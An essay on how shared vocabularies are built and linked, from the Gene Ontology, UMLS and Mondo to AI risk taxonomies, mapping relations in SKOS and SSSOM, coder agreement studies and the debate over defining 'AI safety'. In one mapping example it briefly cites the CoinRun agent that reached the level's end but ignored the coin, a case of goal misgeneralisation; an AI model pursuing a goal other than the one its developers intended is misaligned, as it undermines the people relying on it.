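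*Gene Ontology* (Ashburner, Ball and colleagues, 2000) presented a common vocabulary for the yeast, fly and mouse databases. The vocabulary describes what gene products do, so the databases could use it without first settling on a shared definition of a gene.

Biologists also used the word "function" in different senses. They might say that the function of the protein tubulin is a chemical activity, or that it is to form part of the spindle that separates chromosomes. Ashburner and colleagues therefore built three ontologies. "Molecular function" covers biochemical activities, "biological process" covers the larger objectives these activities serve, and "cellular component" covers the places where a gene product is active.

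An annotation links a gene product to one of the terms. One of their examples is a yeast protein that joins pieces of DNA:

| Part of the annotation | Example |
|---|---|
| Gene product | Cdc9p, from yeast |
| Term | DNA ligation |
| Identifier | GO:0003910 |
| Broader terms | DNA replication, DNA repair, DNA recombination |
| Support | A citation, with a code for the type of evidence |

"DNA ligation" has three broader terms because cells join DNA in all three processes. A biologist who searches for "DNA repair" and everything under it will therefore find Cdc9p, even if no curator linked the protein to "DNA repair" directly. The search will also find fly and mouse proteins under the same terms, whatever their names. *Comprehensive annotation of the enzymes of Drosophila melanogaster* used searches of this kind, run in August 2025, to count the enzymes in humans, yeast and flies. The researchers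 searched for broad enzyme activity terms and all the narrower terms under them, then filtered the results by organism.

The hierarchy can also link an enzyme to processes it plays no part in. Cdc9p joins DNA in all three processes, but in 2000 nobody was sure that a single enzyme did so in the other species. Ashburner and colleagues thought this didn't matter to the ontology, since a search would find the right terms anyway. But if a fly enzyme joined DNA only during repair and a curator gave it the general term, a search for recombination would return it too. To prevent this, somebody would have to notice the difference and create a narrower term.

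The Gene Ontology had about 4,500 terms in April 2000 and 39,906 in July 2025. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1.1 million annotations based on experimental evidence from over 185,000 publications.

Maintaining a shared vocabulary takes a lot of work. In about three years, curators extracted annotations from roughly 15,000 papers, added 768 terms and retired 4,173. Some of the retired terms recorded only that a protein binds to a modified histone, one of the proteins that DNA wraps around. Their replacements distinguish proteins that add the modifications, remove them or respond to them. For this change alone, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand.

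### What makes a vocabulary last

In 1998 James Cimino, a physician and informatics researcher, published *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, a list of twelve requirements. The most basic is that each term should stand for exactly one concept. Several others cover how to change a vocabulary without damaging the records that already use it.

Cimino wanted identifiers to carry no meaning. If the code for a disease starts with the number of the chapter on lungs, and doctors later discover that the disease is an immune disorder, the vocabulary's editors have to either change the code, which breaks the link to old records, or keep a misleading one. The digits in GO:0003910 don't encode anything about DNA, so new discoveries can't make them wrong.

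Concepts should also be permanent. Editors may retire a concept or improve its name, but they should not delete it or give it a new meaning. Cimino's example is "non-A, non-B hepatitis", which doctors diagnosed before anyone had identified the hepatitis C virus. Many of these patients had hepatitis C, but renaming the old concept "hepatitis C" would give all of them a diagnosis that no doctor had made. The Gene Ontology keeps retired terms on record and, where possible, points to a replacement.

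A vocabulary needs several levels of detail because people know more about some things than about others. Ashburner and colleagues compare two proteins. Biologists understand the first protein's chemical activity and its role in cell death, but they know only that the second is attached to a membrane. A curator would have to guess about the second protein if the vocabulary had only detailed terms, and would have to leave out most of what biologists know about the first if it had only broad ones.

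Cimino also wanted a concept to be allowed several parents, as "DNA ligation" has. He objected to leftover categories such as "pneumonia, not elsewhere classified", because the meaning of that category changes whenever someone adds another kind of pneumonia to the list, even if nobody edits the category itself.

### Linking vocabularies that already exist

The Gene Ontology started almost from scratch, but medicine already had many vocabularies, and hospitals, libraries and researchers had years of records that used them. The US National Library of Medicine therefore built the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), first released in 1991, to connect the vocabularies without replacing them.

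*FEDRR*, a paper on errors in large ontologies, illustrates the method with high blood pressure. SNOMED CT, a large terminology for health records, has the names "Hypertension", "High blood pressure" and "Hypertensive disorder". The US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus has "Hypertension" and "Vascular Hypertensive Disorder". The UMLS gives each name from each source its own identifier, then groups all five under one concept identifier, C0020538. A program that uses the concept identifier can recognise records under any of these names, and neither source vocabulary has to change.

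The system also has to handle names with several meanings. *Exploiting MeSH indexing in MEDLINE to generate a data set* gives the example of "cold", which can mean a low temperature, the common cold, a sensation, a homeopathic medicine or chronic obstructive lung disease (abbreviated COLD). The UMLS lists these as five concepts, but a program reading a patient's notes still has to work out from context which one the doctor meant.

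By 2021 the UMLS covered about 4.4 million concepts from 218 vocabularies in 25 languages, according to *The Unified Medical Language System at 30 Years*. *A Neuro-ontology for the neurological examination* reports that as many as 58 sources contributed the concept "aphasia" (a loss of language) to the 2019 release.

Because the UMLS preserves the relations between terms in each source, it also preserves the disagreements between sources. If two sources classify a disease differently, the user gets both classifications and has to choose. This is fine for someone searching the literature, but a program that needs a single consistent hierarchy cannot use the UMLS as it stands.

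### Rules for ontologies that do not overlap

The success of the Gene Ontology inspired many more ontologies, often with concepts specific to one discipline. *Coordinating virus research* recounts how biologists began to worry that the ontologies would become as isolated as the databases they were supposed to connect. In *The OBO Foundry* (2007), the philosopher Barry Smith and colleagues described shared principles meant to prevent this. Ontologies in the Foundry should be open, use a common format and define their terms.

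The most controversial principle was that the ontologies should not overlap. Only one ontology should define each term, and the others should refer to that definition. For example, an ontology of human anatomy that needs the term "cell" should take it from the ontology of cell types.

In *How orthogonal are the OBO Foundry ontologies?*, Ghazvinian, Noy and Musen (2011) checked 53 candidate ontologies for terms with the same name. By September 2010, 96% of the ontologies had at least one term that another ontology had defined separately, and only 30% reused any term from another. But only about 3% of terms overlapped, and reuse had grown in a year from 4.0% to 5.4% of terms. Even so, Ghazvinian and colleagues concluded that it would be exceptionally difficult, and perhaps impossible, to remove the overlap completely.

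Some of the overlap should probably stay. The frog and zebrafish anatomy ontologies shared 109 of the 135 overlapping terms among the Foundry's first six full members. A frog's heart and a fish's heart have the same name but are different organs, and forcing the two ontologies to share one definition would lose that difference. The method counts such terms as overlap but misses concepts that two ontologies define under different names, so the true overlap could be higher or lower than 3%.

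Jackson, Matentzoglu and colleagues later turned most of the other principles into automated tests, because volunteer review had been inconsistent and too slow (*OBO Foundry in 2021*, 2021). All 175 active ontologies passed the tests for format, identifiers, a named contact person and a way for users to make suggestions, but only 19 passed the test for definitions.

The result for definitions makes the ontologies look worse than they are, because the principle asks for definitions of most terms, but an ontology fails the test if even one is missing or duplicated. Still, Jackson and colleagues concede that many of the ontologies break many of the principles, and the Foundry does not require members to follow all of them. Publicity seems to have helped, since the number of errors fell significantly within months after the Foundry showed maintainers a public table of their errors in early 2020.

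### How many rare diseases are there?

Overlap between lists is a more serious problem when they differ on what exists. Medicine has dozens of lists of diseases, and the links between them are often unreliable. Two of the main lists give "Hoffman syndrome" as an exact synonym for different diseases, one a muscle disorder with an underactive thyroid and the other an immune deficiency with limb malformations. A program that matched diseases by name would merge the two.

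Errors also build up along a chain of links. In *Mondo*, Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues (2025) started from Refsum disease, an inherited disorder, and followed the existing links through five lists. Each imprecise link led further from the original disease, until the chain had joined adult Refsum disease to infantile Refsum disease, Zellweger syndrome and other separate conditions.

Mondo, a disease ontology begun in 2017, reconciles about 100,000 concepts from 21 sources into just over 25,000. Once a month, software imports changes from the sources and looks for new diseases that may already be in Mondo under another name. A curator checks each proposed match. If a disease has no match, it gets a new Mondo identifier. Mondo also records which source supports each name and classification, and an organisation can get a version that displays its preferred names.

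Specialists often disagree about whether to count similar conditions as one disease or several. Mondo usually keeps both views. For example, one source lists two inherited eye diseases that other experts regard as forms of a single disease caused by the gene RPE65. Mondo has a term for each and a broader term that covers both. It can't keep both views when experts disagree about whether something is a disease at all, so its curators have to consult the literature, specialists and sometimes patients' groups, and then decide.

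Using the reconciled list, Mondo, Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues counted 10,393 rare diseases in *How many rare diseases are there?* (2020). Officials and researchers often give a figure of about 7,000. The count included only Mondo's most specific terms, so "tetralogy of Fallot" counted but the broader "congenital heart disease" did not.

Counting the most specific terms makes the total depend on how finely specialists divide diseases. For instance, Mondo has more than 100 genetic subtypes of one severe form of childhood epilepsy, which a doctor who classifies by symptoms might count as one disease. The difference therefore does not mean that doctors had overlooked 3,000 illnesses. Haendel and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and asked for internationally consistent criteria. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases*, a newer paper, still gives a figure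 of just over 6,500.

Slides by Haendel (2022) show that only 333 of 10,443 rare diseases appeared in all five of the main sources behind the count. The sources overlap so little partly because they have different purposes, and some leave out diseases with environmental causes.

The way specialists divide diseases also affects which drugs qualify for financial incentives. In the United States, a company can get incentives to develop a drug for a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people. If specialists divide a common disease into subtypes, some of the subtypes might fall below that limit.

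### Do people choose the same code?

Even a vocabulary with precise concepts and permanent identifiers can fail if people apply it differently. In several studies, trained people coded the same clinical material with SNOMED CT. *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* reports its own result and those of two earlier studies, by Andrews and colleagues and by Chiang and colleagues.

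| Study | Who chose the codes | How often they fully agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews and colleagues | Three professional coding companies | 33% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Three physicians | 44% or 53%, depending on the software |
| *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* | Two annotators, compared with a reference answer | 21.6% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different material and measured agreement differently. But in two of the three, the coders agreed on well under half of the material. Understanding is also only part of the problem, since the physicians' agreement changed with the program they used to look up codes.

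Full agreement is a strict standard. If one coder chooses "pneumonia" and another chooses "bacterial pneumonia", they count as disagreeing, although a search for pneumonia and its subtypes would find both records. A single percentage doesn't separate disagreements like this from more harmful ones.

The same problem occurs with the International Classification of Diseases, which is older than SNOMED CT. In *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, three doctors used it to code the same cases. Only 18% of the codes were chosen by all three doctors, while 52% were chosen by only one.

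Medical coders can agree more often without any change to the definitions. In *Web-Based Information Infrastructure Increases the Interrater Reliability of Medical Coders*, coders agreed more often once the software suggested codes that experts had already used for similar items. They also chose single ready-made codes more often, instead of building their own combinations. But greater agreement does not guarantee greater accuracy, since two coders can accept the same wrong suggestion.

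### Should an ontology describe reality or usage?

Cimino wrote about concepts, which suggests that a vocabulary should record how doctors think. Barry Smith and Werner Ceusters, a physician and ontologist, objected that people can have concepts of things that do not exist. They wanted ontologies to represent the kinds of things science finds in the world. On this view, "suspected pneumonia" is not a kind of pneumonia, because it describes what a doctor knows and the patient may not have the disease. Listing it under "pneumonia" will cause patients without pneumonia to be counted as cases.

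Smith and Ceusters also thought that realism would help make ontologies compatible. Communities have different concepts but share one world, so ontologies that describe that world correctly should fit together.

The philosopher Gary Merrill replied to the realists in 2010 that many of their criticisms of medical terminologies were sound but did not depend on realism. A developer can distinguish a disease from a suspicion of it simply because a hospital needs to count the two separately. Merrill saw no need for a philosophical theory about which general kinds exist, and thought developers should judge an ontology by how well it serves its purpose.

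Merrill seems right that good practice does not require the theory, and the recent changes to the Gene Ontology can support either side. Its curators retired some terms for chemical reactions that do not occur in living things, which a realist would approve of. They retired others because of usage, since biologists had used them rarely or inconsistently. Mondo's practice is also mixed, since its curators accept several classifications of one disease but ask experts whether a disputed disease is real.

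Realism helps most when people can examine the thing they disagree about, as when biologists test whether an enzyme joins DNA. Experiments alone cannot settle whether two groups of patients have one disease or two, because the answer also depends on whether doctors care more about the cause or the treatment.

### What data lose when they travel

Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science, has studied the curators who maintain biological databases. In *Data-Centric Biology* (2016), Leonelli argues that data can move between laboratories only if curators first detach them from the setting that produced them and label them with general terms. The next user then has to recover enough details of that setting to judge what the data show. Those details may include the strain of the organism, how the laboratory kept it and skills that the researchers never wrote down.

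Gene Ontology curators retired the term "negative regulation of necrotic cell death" because it described the outcome of disturbing a gene in an experiment. If biologists disable a gene and more cells die, the gene's normal function may be to prevent cell death, but the cells may also be dying for an indirect reason. Anyone who applied the term to the gene could therefore mistake the result of one experiment for the gene's normal function.

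The citation and evidence code in every annotation partly address Leonelli's criticism, since they let a user go back to the original paper. But a biologist who has never worked with flies may not know which details of a fly experiment to look for. Leonelli also stresses that curators' choices of terms reflect views about how biology works. Researchers who never send the curators comments have to use distinctions that other people chose.

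### Conditions for success

Nobody seems to have systematically compared successful biomedical vocabularies with failed ones, and much of their history was written by the people who built them. Still, the records suggest that four conditions probably helped the successful ones.

The founders of the Gene Ontology could compare genome sequences, which gave evidence, independent of their vocabularies, that yeast and fly biologists were often studying versions of the same gene. The disease lists combined in Mondo had much less in common, and their developers still disagree about where one disease ends and another begins. Groups that disagree about a word like "fairness" have no shared data equivalent to genome sequences.

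Somebody also has to pay the curators. US government grants supported the Gene Ontology from the beginning, and *A compendium of human gene functions derived from evolutionary modelling* reports about 4,000 new annotations from publications each month. The OBO Foundry, which relies on volunteers, had trouble keeping even its list of ontologies up to date. When it checked 201 of them in 2018, 45 were obsolete and it could find no contact person for another 6. Vasilevsky and colleagues mention an apparent exception, the anatomy ontology Uberon, which has done well for more than a decade with little dedicated funding. But other institutions presumably pay its contributors' salaries.

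Biologists could use the Gene Ontology almost at once. In its first major test, on the newly sequenced fly genome, half of the genes received annotations with little human effort. It also helped biologists interpret about 100 yeast experiments, which had identified a group of genes that were active together. The genes' names meant little to most biologists, but the annotations showed that many of the genes help proteins fold. Mondo has practical uses too, such as at the US National Organization for Rare Disorders, which presents information on more than 10,000 Mondo diseases to patients. It is hard to tell how much early use improved these vocabularies and how much their existing quality attracted users.

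The evidence most clearly supports letting people correct terms. The Gene Ontology retired about a tenth of its terms in three years, so a fixed version would by now contain thousands of terms that its curators reject. Mondo's developers handle more than 70 proposed edits a month. Specialists in inherited blood disorders thought Mondo's division of alpha thalassaemia into only two subtypes was too crude, so they worked with the curators to restructure it.

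Corrections to the Gene Ontology can make the same analysis give different results, so Aleksander and colleagues ask researchers to state which release they used.

Language models may reduce the work of curation. In an early test on several ontologies, including the Gene Ontology, however, some of the definitions they wrote were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The Gene Ontology's developers have since begun to evaluate an agent that uses newer models. Mondo's developers already routinely use AI systems to propose and make edits, with a human curator involved in every change.

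## Linking AI vocabularies without merging them

The AI communities could keep their own terms if someone recorded how the underlying concepts are related. The Unified Medical Language System does this for medicine, and some of the methods are already used in AI. For example, IBM links lists of AI risks using the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), a format its documentation describes as geared to bioinformatics. Some of SSSOM's developers also worked on the disease ontology Mondo.

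### Existing vocabularies for AI risk

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), begun in 2021 at Trinity College Dublin, gives companies a machine-readable way to describe an AI system and its risks for the EU's AI Act. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIRO has 56 classes, such as "AI provider" and "hazard", and 61 relations between them. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, adds 402 more specific concepts.

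ISO defines "risk" in terms of an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it in terms of harm. AIRO addresses this with a third definition, under which a risk is uncertainty about an AI system that could lead to harm. It also separates a risk's "consequence", which affects objectives, from its "impact" on people, society or the environment. For the retailer that screens job applicants, losing capable applicants would be a consequence, and an applicant's exclusion from work would be an impact. This distinction keeps both concerns visible, but a company still needs the Act's definition to show compliance.

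Golpayegani and colleagues looked at 63 works that cite AIRO and found that 22 reused it. Of 58 works that cite VAIR, 8 reused it. Most of the others cited the ontologies only as background or related work. The team has also contributed both ontologies to the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which is maintained by a community group (DPVCG) at the web standards body W3C. Version 2.2 of the DPV and its extensions contain 9,590 concepts, according to W3C release notes, but the 2025 edition of the part on AI, *AI Technology Concepts*, lists only three contributors, two of whom developed AIRO. It is not a W3C standard. Golpayegani and colleagues know of only two studies that have reused AIRO through the DPV.

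In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) describe an MIT database that now holds 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts most of those risks into 24 categories. They wanted to reduce confusion over words like "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak personal details from its training data or that people are free from government surveillance. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 categories.

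Researchers have used the repository's categories for varied purposes. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses them to classify topics in financial news, and *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the repository's risks with those that developers mention and those that news reports describe. But MIT publishes the repository as a spreadsheet, so others have to build the machine-readable links.

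Of these efforts, IBM's AI Risk Atlas borrows most from biomedicine. According to *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025), IBM built the accompanying tools with LinkML, a data-modelling language that biomedical researchers developed, and stores its mappings in the SSSOM format. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools link nine lists of risks, including MIT's, and take their concept of risk largely from AIRO and the DPV. An online demonstration has had more than 5,700 visits, which show interest but don't measure whether anyone manages risks differently as a result.

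The Atlas also shows why the type of link matters. It puts "hallucination", a model's production of false content, under "Robustness", although a model that hallucinates equally often in all conditions would be robust by ISO's definition. Its page on hallucination gives two terms from other lists under the single heading "related risks", but they relate to hallucination in different ways. "Confabulation" is nearly the same thing, whereas "overreliance" is a mistake made by the person who trusts the model.

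Other vocabularies are available, but there is less evidence of their use. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) has permanent identifiers and mappings to other lists. The Artificial Intelligence Ontology has 444 concepts and is available on BioPortal, a website for biomedical ontologies. IEEE 7007, a 2021 standard from an engineering association, provides an ontology for ethically driven robots. Golpayegani and colleagues do not include it among the ten related ontologies they review, though they do not claim to cover everything.

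### Five relations, and which of them form chains

Many vocabularies use the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS) format. W3C (2009) defined five mapping relations for it. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from W3C.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | People can use either concept in a wide range of searches | "Hypertension" and "high blood pressure" |
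| Close | People can use either concept in some searches | "Hallucination" and "confabulation" |
| Broader | The second concept includes the first | "Adversarial robustness" to "robustness" |
| Narrower | The second concept is part of the first | "Robustness" to "adversarial robustness" |
| Related | The concepts have a connection, but neither includes the other | "Hallucination" and "overreliance" |

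In SKOS, only exact matches can be chained: if A is an exact match for B, and B for C, then A is an exact match for C. W3C did not apply this rule to close matches because it wanted to avoid "compound errors". *Key Choices in the Design of Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS)* (2013) explains that a close match holds in a given context, and the next link may belong to a different one.

SSSOM's *Applying Chaining Rules* is more permissive. It allows chains of broader or narrower matches because these "nearly always hold true". For example, if resistance to altered images is a kind of adversarial robustness, which is a kind of robustness, then resistance to altered images is a kind of robustness. The rules also allow other relations to be inferred through an exact match, so if A is the same as B and B is related to C, then A is related to C. They still do not allow a close match to be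 inferred from two others.

Marking links as exact matches can also equate categories that should stay separate. The MIT repository has separate categories for AI that pursues its own goals against human ones (misalignment) and for AI that lacks capability or robustness. Suppose a curator links both to "Safety and Robustness", the heading in Qi and colleagues' survey of AI agents, and marks each link as exact. Exact matches work in both directions, so software can follow the links from misalignment to the survey's heading and then to lack of capability or robustness, and treat the two categories as the same. The curator should have recorded the survey's heading as broader than either category.

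Sun raised this problem on a W3C mailing list, using a case in which one of the two concepts was a subtype of the other. The conclusion that they were identical was false, but it broke none of SKOS's formal rules, so a standard check would not have found it.

### Mapping "robustness" and "alignment"

A useful mapping also records who made it and why. An example in IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* links "Violent Crimes" to "Harmful output" and records the relation ("related"), the author, the date, a comment and how the link was made (by hand). SSSOM also has a field for confidence, from 0 to 1.

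The reason for a link is especially important for AI terms. A sample record in SSSOM's documentation matches a human condition to an animal one because both are called "abnormal adipose tissue morphology". Matching by name works fairly well for body tissue but would work badly for "robustness". IBM's software can also propose links by comparing the wording of two risks or by prompting a language model, and IBM calls human checking of the results "essential".

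Three concepts from earlier in the history of these terms are enough for an example:

- **Robustness**, in ISO/IEC's 2021 report on neural networks, means maintaining a level of performance under any circumstances.
- **Objective robustness**, in the early version of the CoinRun paper by Langosco and colleagues, means still pursuing the intended goal when conditions change.
- **Alignment**, in Iason Gabriel's 2020 work on ethics, means roughly that an AI system follows principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

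An engineer and a philosopher might record the following links. Both people and their confidence scores are invented.

| From | To | Relation | Reason | Confidence | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Objective robustness | Related | The CoinRun agent reliably reached the end of the level but ignored the coin | 0.90 | Engineer |
| Objective robustness | Alignment | Related | A system can keep pursuing a goal that its developers chose and other people consider unfair | 0.95 | Philosopher |
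| Robustness | Alignment | Related | The emergency model ranks patients consistently at four hospitals but favours those who complain loudly | 0.90 | Philosopher |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Misalignment (MIT repository) | Broader | The repository names goal misgeneralisation as one source of misalignment | 0.85 | Engineer |

Three of the four links are labelled "related", which means software should not substitute one concept for the other. The reason given for each link explains how the concepts differ.

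Suppose the two curators had used "close" instead. The engineer is compiling a reading list on what happens to AI systems when conditions change. Papers on robustness and on objective robustness both belong in it, so the engineer records the two terms as a close match. The philosopher is compiling a list on systems with the wrong goals and records a close match between objective robustness and alignment, because both are useful search terms. Each link is defensible for its own list, but a program that treats "close" as "the same" will equate maintaining performance with following fair principles. A foundation using the program to find its alignment grants could then count a study of how well speech recognition works with cheap microphones.

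Multiplying the confidence scores would not solve this, because the conclusion would be wrong even if both links were right. If each curator were 90% sure and their errors were independent, the product, 81%, would be the probability that both links are right for their own purposes.

Small differences can also add up across a chain of linked concepts. If each concept covers 100 cases and shares 80 with the next, the first and third might share only 60, and the first and sixth might share none. The existing links between disease lists led from adult Refsum disease to other conditions in a similar way.

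To repair such a chain, a curator has to know which links it used. SSSOM could already mark a mapping as the result of chaining, but it could not record which mappings had been chained. *Transparent provenance for derived semantic mappings in SSSOM* proposes a field that records them, so that someone who deletes a bad link can also find every mapping that software derived from it.

### Do people classify AI risks in the same way?

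Mappings are much less useful if people cannot agree on which concept a case belongs to. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can sort new risks into the repository's categories. The closest thing to a test is *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI risks that 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. A language model sorted passages from company documents into the 24 categories, and people independently coded a sample of 500.

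A passage can mention several risks, so Saeri and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two coders share by the number of different labels they used in total. In one passage, Intel warns about bias in language models and says that people can manipulate them to spread "misinformation, phishing emails, or social engineering attacks". The published example has two labels for this passage, discrimination and fraud. A coder who chose both and added the repository's category for disinformation would match on two labels out of three, a score of 0.67. Average agreement between pairs of people was lower, ranging from 0.48 to 0.64.

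Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, also measured agreement on whether incident reports matched a precise question, either about injuries and damage from self-driving vehicles or about chatbots and self-harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) measured agreement on how to classify people's responses to incidents.

| Task | Measure | Between people | Between model and people |
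|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage acknowledge an AI risk? (Saeri and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.43–0.72 | 0.64–0.88 |
| Which of the 24 risks? (Saeri and colleagues) | Jaccard | 0.48–0.64 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Does an incident match the question on self-driving vehicles? (Mengesha and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Does an incident match the question on chatbots? (Mengesha and colleagues) | Kappa | 0.68 | 0.81 |
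| What was the response to an incident? (*When AI Fails, What's Next?*) | Kappa | 0.76 | 0.84 and 0.88 |

In every row, the model agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. This makes models look useful for sorting large collections, but it does not show that they are more accurate than people. If people's answers vary around a typical reading and the model usually gives that reading, it will agree with each person fairly well even where that reading is wrong.

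The averages also obscure some weaknesses. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the two annotators' agreement on the category "protections against conflicts of interest" was only 0.17. Mengesha and colleagues had only three or four raters per topic and suspect that one perfect score arose because a rater had seen the model's labels. When they asked only whether a report described the right kind of harm from self-driving vehicles, people agreed well (0.80) but the model did worse (0.51).

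*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents and put the ones the models could not agree on in a separate group. This seems sensible, because forcing a single answer would hide the cases where the categories are unclear.

All of these results concern sorting cases into one list. A mapping requires people to choose the relation between concepts from two lists, and none of the studies measured whether two people would choose the same one. That would be easy to test by giving an engineer and a philosopher the same pairs of definitions and comparing the relations they choose.

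### Where the comparison with biology fails

A company may care a great deal whether a failure of its product is called "misalignment" or "lack of robustness", because lack of robustness sounds like an ordinary defect, while misalignment suggests a system with the wrong goals. Saeri and colleagues found that 85% of the general-purpose AI developers in their sample publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The companies may have avoided the subject or thought it less relevant to investors. Recording misalignment and lack of robustness as an exact match would change the misalignment figure, because every developer that admitted its models could be unreliable would seem to have acknowledged misalignment too.

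Organisations that maintain AI vocabularies can also have commercial interests. IBM has explored adding its risk tools to one of its main products. Eticas publishes its established categories but keeps its emerging concepts in an internal version.

AI terms also have legal and moral weight. Researchers may have to repeat an analysis when Gene Ontology curators retire a term, but when the EU narrowed the definition of "safety component", some AI systems were no longer classed as high-risk. A mapping can show how the old and new definitions differ, but it doesn't let a company choose which one to follow. Moral terms are even harder to map, because no experiment can settle which principles are fair in the way that biologists can test whether an enzyme joins DNA. Two curators may disagree about a link to "alignment" because they disagree about justice.

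The subject matter of AI vocabularies also changes faster than that of biological ones. The yeast enzyme Cdc9p still joins DNA as it did in 2000, even if biologists now know more about it, whereas AIRO's developers worked through seven versions of the AI Act before it became law. When the final text dropped some high-risk uses, they kept the corresponding concepts in VAIR, much as Cimino recommended for medical vocabularies, but they did not publish separate releases for the earlier versions. IBM's Atlas had four main categories in March 2025 and has since added a fifth, for AI agents.

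A defender of the analogy could reply that diseases are a better comparison than genes, since people also dispute the boundaries of diseases and money can depend on the outcome. Mondo's curators have still linked the main disease lists, often by keeping both sides' categories under a broader one. AI curators could do the same with several kinds of alignment, without deciding which one should be called "alignment".

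This reply is convincing about money and disagreement, but less so about speed and moral disputes. Mondo also has curators who keep revising it, and its users have a practical reason to choose a particular disease identifier. Nobody requires people who write AI papers or policies to identify which concept of "alignment" they mean. Unless they start doing this, curators will have to guess from the text, and the studies of agreement suggest that their guesses will often differ.

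## When a shared term helps and when it hides a difference

Keeping separate vocabularies and linking them takes constant work. The communities could instead share a word and agree on what it covers. Two philosophers have proposed this for "AI safety", but other researchers have found that broad terms make it easy to confuse different things.

### The case for a broad "AI safety"

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define the field by its aim, a view they call the Safety Conception. On this view, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. Research on biased hiring software would therefore count just as much as research on loss of control.

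Many people in the field already describe it in similarly broad terms, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the concept that guides them in practice is narrower than the one they believe they are applying. As evidence, they quote a study of the field's culture, which says that its members generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". They also cite an introductory guide that uses "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", a term for work on systems with human-level general intelligence. Wikipedia's article defines the field broadly but then says that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. These are selected quotations, so they show that the narrow concept exists but not how common it is.

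They use conceptual engineering, which means working out what a word ought to mean given the purposes it serves. In their view, the term "AI safety" should explain why the field's central projects belong together and help to reduce harm.

The shared term "AI safety" helps when it groups work with a common aim. A philosopher who asks whether intelligent agents would seek power and an engineer who writes software to detect unusual inputs both hope to prevent harm from AI, though their work seems to have little in common. A definition that covered only future catastrophes would leave out much of the engineer's work, since most experiments use present systems. It would also separate problems with a common cause. A language model can produce hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training text contained both. Some writers treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, but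 that would leave out the philosopher.

For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and consults experts solely by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The first should prevent the most harm, because the others rule out some useful projects in advance. In the second community, two teams could run almost the same experiment, and only the team that mentioned future systems would count as doing safety research.

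Someone who worries about extinction might object that a broad field would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not. They want AI companies to stop separating "ethics" and "safety" teams, and politicians to hear from both kinds of researcher.

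The argument gives a good reason not to dismiss research because of its label. But the first community does best largely because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it chooses projects well. A real foundation has to estimate how much harm a project will prevent, and a broader definition of "safety" would not improve its estimates. The foundation might favour the harms that are easiest to measure. Specialists in one kind of harm might also make more progress on it than a mixed group would.

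Even the Safety Conception does not cover all of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and transparency as a value in itself. A project that helps emergency patients find out why a model ranked them low could fall outside the definition if it was not meant to prevent future harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that such work matters and can belong to another field. But a company that merged its ethics team into a safety team that used this definition might well stop doing that work.

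### How experts rated a common taxonomy

The ninth place for a standard taxonomy in *AI Security Priorities* looks like an endorsement of common terms, but it rests on very few opinions. The survey behind it covered 68 possible projects in AI security, which is only part of what people mean by AI safety. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society rated the projects' importance at a workshop, and seven others estimated the effort. The researchers then counted existing efforts and calculated

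cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The taxonomy scored 15.2 for importance, compared with 46.9 for the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. The taxonomy did well on cost-effectiveness because it seemed fairly easy and few others were working on it. It came tenth by raw score but ninth in the published list, which leaves out a higher-scoring project that appears among the most important ones.

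The importance scores are also very sensitive to individual ratings. The experts gave ratings from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. The published mean and standard deviation imply that ten experts rated the taxonomy and exactly one gave it a 5. If that person had given it a 4, its importance score would have fallen to 6.2 and the taxonomy would have dropped out of the ten most cost-effective projects.

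*AI Security Priorities* warns against standardising too early and suggests a glossary that shows where several definitions coexist. It also recommends separating disagreements that a clearer definition could resolve from disagreements about goals, and documenting the latter without trying to resolve them.

### When easy progress counts as safety

A broad term lets people report progress on one part of a subject as progress on the whole. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting general improvements in AI as improvements in safety. The paper examines which safety tests a developer could do better on just by building a more capable model.

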